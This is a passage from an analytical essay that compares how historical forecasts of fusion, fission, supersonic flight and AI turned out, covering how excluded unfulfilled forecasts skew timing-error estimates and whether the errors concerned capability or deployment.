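But a timing error can be calculated only for an event that has happened. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's final sample, 187 had no recorded date of fulfilment and were excluded from the calculation. The effect is largest for expert opinion. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had come true, on average about six years earlier than forecast, and that average leaves out the other 39. A similar calculation for fusion would include Cockcroft's forecast of break-even but leave out Bhabha's forecast of a power station.

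Not all of the missing forecasts were too optimistic. One, about population rather than technology, predicted that Japan would have 133 million people in 2000, a level it has never reached. But when a predicted invention has not yet appeared, the forecaster nearly always named too early a date. The finding of balanced errors therefore probably understates optimism about technology. The 2013 study, on which Mullins modelled the later one, may have the same weakness.

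Forecasts can still be too cautious, as RCA's was. Shannon thought in 1963 that this was the more common mistake, because people extend the past in a straight line while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. Some recent AI forecasts fit his view. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* found that ten milestones had happened by the scoring date, when experts had expected nine. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as the computing power used. Most of these forecasts covered only a few years and specific tasks, so they are a poor comparison for Simon's, but they do show that AI forecasters don't always predict progress too early.

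### Working technology without customers

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, tried to separate the question of whether a technology worked from whether anyone used it. They took 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources, including a novel, written between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior Army scientists then judged whether each system existed. A system counted if there was a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental deployment in any country.

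The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about information, such as sensors, communications and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, and forecasts about physical things, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that need a direct view of the target scored lowest, at 0.50. The gap between information and physical technology is unlikely to be due to chance. Albright had found a similar gap in *The Year 2000*.

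This test is far more lenient than the Tauri Group's. A system that existed long before 2020 counted as a success, and the researchers turned hedged statements about what might be possible into plain forecasts. They also ran a laboratory that depends on long-term research, so they had some interest in finding such forecasts useful. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count new technologies that no one had forecast.

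Their test is still useful for the postwar forecasts. If a forecast needs only a working system to succeed, those of Concorde sales and nuclear capacity become successes, because the aircraft flew and the reactors ran. Bhabha's forecast of a fusion power station and Simon's forecast of a machine that could do any work remain failures, so AI does resemble fusion on this measure.

### Doubtful cases

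Eight of the nine AI forecasts in the main table were capability errors, as were all four fusion forecasts without a funding condition. The forecasts for fission and supersonic flight were more mixed than one might expect.

Forecasts for nuclear transport were wrong mainly about what could be built. The largest error was the nuclear bomber, which, like fusion, nobody could have built by the dates forecast, in this case by the Air Force. Nuclear submarines and icebreakers came into use, and nobody had forecast large sales of ships like the *Savannah*. The deployment errors in fission were in forecasts for power stations.

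The British committee's forecast of demand for 500 supersonic airliners by 1970 failed for both reasons. No such airliner was ready for passengers in 1970, and hardly any airline bought Concorde when it was ready. Boeing's 2707 is harder to classify because Congress ended its funding before anyone had shown it could work. More money might have produced an aircraft, though probably not by 1974.

The AI forecasts look uniform partly because of their wording. Simon wrote that machines would be *capable* of any work, and treated which work employers would actually give them as a separate, economic question. Low demand could not make such a forecast wrong. Planners of reactors and airliners, by contrast, more often forecast how many there would be. The few early forecasts about the spread of AI and automation also did badly. Most psychologists never adopted computer programs as theories, as one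 forecast had expected they would. RAND's automation panel wrongly expected machines to displace a quarter of the workforce by the late 1970s.

Comparing capability errors only with each other is therefore fairer. Outside AI and fusion, the clear cases in the table are the first Shuttle flight (1.3), NASA's internal Moon schedule (1.4), Concorde's entry into service (1.8), Ware's forecast of computer speed (2.0) and the nuclear aircraft (at least 14.8). All but the nuclear aircraft were late by a factor of two or less. The median is about 2.9 for AI's eight capability errors and about 3.5 for fusion's four.
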